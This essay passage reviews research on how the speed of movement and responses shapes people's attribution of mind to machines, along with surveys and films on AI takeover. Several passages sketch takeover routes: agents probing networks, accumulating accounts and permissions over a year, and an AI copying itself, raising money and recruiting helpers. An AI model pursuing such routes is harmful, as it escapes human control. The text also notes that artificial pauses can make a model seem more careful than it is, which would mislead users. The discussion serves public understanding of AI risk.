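In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007), Morewedge, Preston and Wegner tested whether people attribute more mind to things that move at about human speed. In their first study, 240 people rated 22 targets, including animals, plants and a rock, on how fast each moves and how much it appears to have a mind. They gave higher mind ratings to animals they thought of as moving at close to human speed than to much faster or slower ones. The animals' brain weights did not predict the mind ratings.

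Familiar animals differ in many ways besides speed, so the next study used 63 students and nine films of robots, moving shapes and plastic figures such as Godzilla, each made in slow, medium and fast versions. The students rated how conscious, intelligent, thoughtful and intentional each target seemed. Ratings were highest at the medium speed, which matched a human walking rhythm, and lowest at the fast speed. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that very fast movement may have looked automatic.

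A third study, with 49 students, found the same pattern for people on a city street, who seemed to have the most mind when they walked at the normal speed of about 1.35 metres a second. In the fourth, 94 students watched a purple blob ooze down a street at a constant speed while the people in the background moved faster, slower or at the same pace. The students saw the most mind in the blob when it kept pace with the people. Relative speed therefore seems to matter, although this effect was small and only just reached statistical significance.

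The explanation is less certain than the pattern. In *Timescale Halo* (2014), Hernandez, Preston and Hepler argue that people may feel more positive about anyone who moves at an average speed, and rate them higher on having a mind as part of that general approval. At least one attempt to repeat the effect failed when all the walking speeds were within the normal human range.

These experiments concerned movement rather than thought, so they apply to AI only by analogy. If the analogy holds, people may be slow to see a purpose in activity much faster or slower than their own. A thousand agents probing a network within a second could look like a fault, and a build-up of accounts and permissions over a year might not look like behaviour at all. A robot that walks towards the camera at human speed, as the Terminator does, is much easier to recognise as an enemy.

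### Whether fast answers seem clever

Skynet's speed is meant to show that it is far more intelligent than people. In experiments, though, people are not always more impressed by faster machines.

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reported seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first two, about 300 people each imagined working in university admissions or in sales and receiving predictions from a colleague or an algorithm, described as arriving either quickly ("immediately", for example) or slowly ("after a long pause"). People rated a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones, but an algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate.

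Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. They thought prediction was hard for people, so effort seemed to help, but easy for a computer, so effort gave no reason to expect a better result. The effects for algorithms were small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, and people in these two studies only read about the delays. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. They were interested in important decisions, such as whether to consider somebody for parole, where users may expect the computer to have more to do.

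What people see while they wait also matters. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built an imitation travel website and had 266 people search it for the same trip. Some got their results at once. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds and saw either a plain progress bar or a changing list of the sites being searched. Everyone got identical flights, but those who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

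In a second experiment, 118 people used two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them.

| What the slow site displayed | Chose it after a 30-second wait | Chose it after a 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| The sites it was searching | 62% | 63% |
| A progress bar only | 42% | 23% |

In *The Labor Illusion*, most people preferred to wait a minute for the same flight results if they could watch the site apparently working. The title refers to the fact that this effort was only an appearance.

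### Delays and displayed thinking in chatbots

Many chatbots now give users similar cues by pausing before they answer or by displaying some of their "thinking". In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people write or give advice with the help of GPT-4o, and delayed each reply so that its first word arrived after 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

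People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than those who waited longer (6.09 and 6.11). They also rated the replies as less useful than the 9-second group did. The delays had no clear effect on trust or on how people used the chatbot. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. The software was actually holding back replies from the same model, so the longer waits involved no extra deliberation.

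In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling, and varied what it displayed. Some people saw five seconds of "thinking", a sentence or two about the chatbot's intentions, before they saw the advice. The chatbot had the same instructions for giving advice in every group.

Displaying thinking that promised empathy raised ratings of the chatbot's warmth from 4.01 to 4.71 out of 7, compared with displaying no thinking. Thinking that promised expertise raised the score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Neither display significantly changed ratings of the chatbot's competence. People who saw no thinking also had no five-second wait, so the wait could explain part of the gains. But the two displays lasted equally long and had different effects, so the words mattered too.

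The largest effect comes from ordinary use outside the laboratory. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer, which appeared word by word, or display a stored one almost at once.

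Many of the stored texts had therefore been shown both ways. Across 265 of them, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters more often called the instant version superficial and incorrect, although the wording was identical. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether visitors rated it lower because they saw no signs of effort or because they skimmed text that appeared suddenly.

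People seem to want to see an answer being written, but not to wait longer for it. In 324,029 conversations, answers that took longer because the provider's computers were busy did no better in the vote. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange also made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

These findings suggest that an answer's timing is a poor guide to how much reasoning produced it, and that a company can change how careful a model seems without changing the model. The company could add a pause to make a system seem careful, while a system that reasoned at length on fast chips could seem careless. The findings don't support a general rule that people trust fast machines or slow ones.

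### Fast replies and slow tasks

People also confuse the speed of a reply with the speed of a whole task. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,237 Americans and 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Of these participants, 401 predicted how long the tasks would take, and the other 836 did them, alone or with GPT-4o.

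On average, the first group accurately predicted how long tasks would take without AI. They expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but the people who used it took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones. By another measure, reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), tasks with AI took 86.2 seconds on average, about twice the predicted 43.3, and people were 10 seconds slower on easy tasks with AI than without it.

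Yu and colleagues found that the delay came from the time people spent writing the request and then reading and using the answer. The model produced its replies in 2.89 seconds on average, so an instant model would have saved less than three seconds. This is a small-scale example of Amdahl's law, and people misjudged its effect even for tasks they could easily picture. The participants also found the work less tiring with AI, which may have made it seem quicker than it was.

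Someone who infers a one-day takeover from a one-second reply may be making the same mistake about a much longer task. The experiment doesn't prove this, since nobody asked the participants about takeovers. An AI acting alone also wouldn't have to wait for a person to read its answers, though it would still face all the other delays.

### What the public expects

Surveys have more often asked the public when very capable AI will arrive than how long a takeover would take. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. AI researchers surveyed two years earlier had given a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task within about 45 years. The researchers were asked about a stricter standard, which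 explains part of the gap. Several prominent forecasters have since moved to dates near the public's, so it would be unfair to dismiss the public's answer as a product of films.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of American adults thought AI could threaten civilisation. The share was 63% in a Politico poll in September 2026, a surprisingly small change given how much AI improved between the two polls. The figures don't show whether people imagine a threat that unfolds overnight or over a generation.

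In a 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope that AI will give people power over others goes with the fear that AI will turn that power against them. With Kate Coughlan, they then asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about these eight hopes and fears. Only two of the eight caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents described robots when asked how they would explain AI to a friend.

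That answer fits what people see in films, but the match doesn't prove that it came from films. In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied the question more directly and found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have shaped their views, or people who already distrust such weapons may choose different films.

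One film, *WarGames*, did influence policy, though on computer security rather than on machines that make their own decisions. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer that then comes close to starting a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it in June 1983. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), he asked his top general a few days later whether such a break-in was possible. The general reported back that the problem was much worse than the president thought, and 15 months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

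### Too sudden to believe, or slow enough to fight

Critics make two opposite complaints about these stories. The first is that they make the danger look absurd. Somebody who knows that software doesn't become self-aware at 2:14 in the morning and fire missiles may dismiss the whole subject. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, complained in 2019 that the *Terminator* films don't fit how people build AI. When *Transcendence* came out, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that it was tempting to treat highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, and that doing so could be humanity's worst mistake.

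The other complaint is that fiction makes the danger look manageable. The heroes have years to organise against a visible enemy that usually has a weak point. Toby Ord objects to the idea that an AI would need robots. He argues that the people who did most harm in history did it by persuading others, and that an AI with internet access could copy itself, raise money and recruit helpers without a body. Someone who expects a robot army may not worry about an AI that has only money and a good reputation.

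Both complaints can be true of the same film, because they concern different stages. *The Terminator* makes the decision too fast and the war too long. A storyteller could fix the first problem by showing how the machine got its goals and access, and the second by letting the attack succeed. Few studios would want a film in which the attack succeeds, but they could show how the machine got its goals and access, and *Colossus* came close to doing so in 1970.

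The philosopher Huw Price defends fiction, arguing that people need imagination to consider the full range of possible futures. Stories cover that range quite well if one includes the less famous ones, from Williamson's helpful robots to the year of hidden preparation in *Robopocalypse*. But they rarely show the stage at which people have evidence and misread it, as OpenAI's staff did in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.
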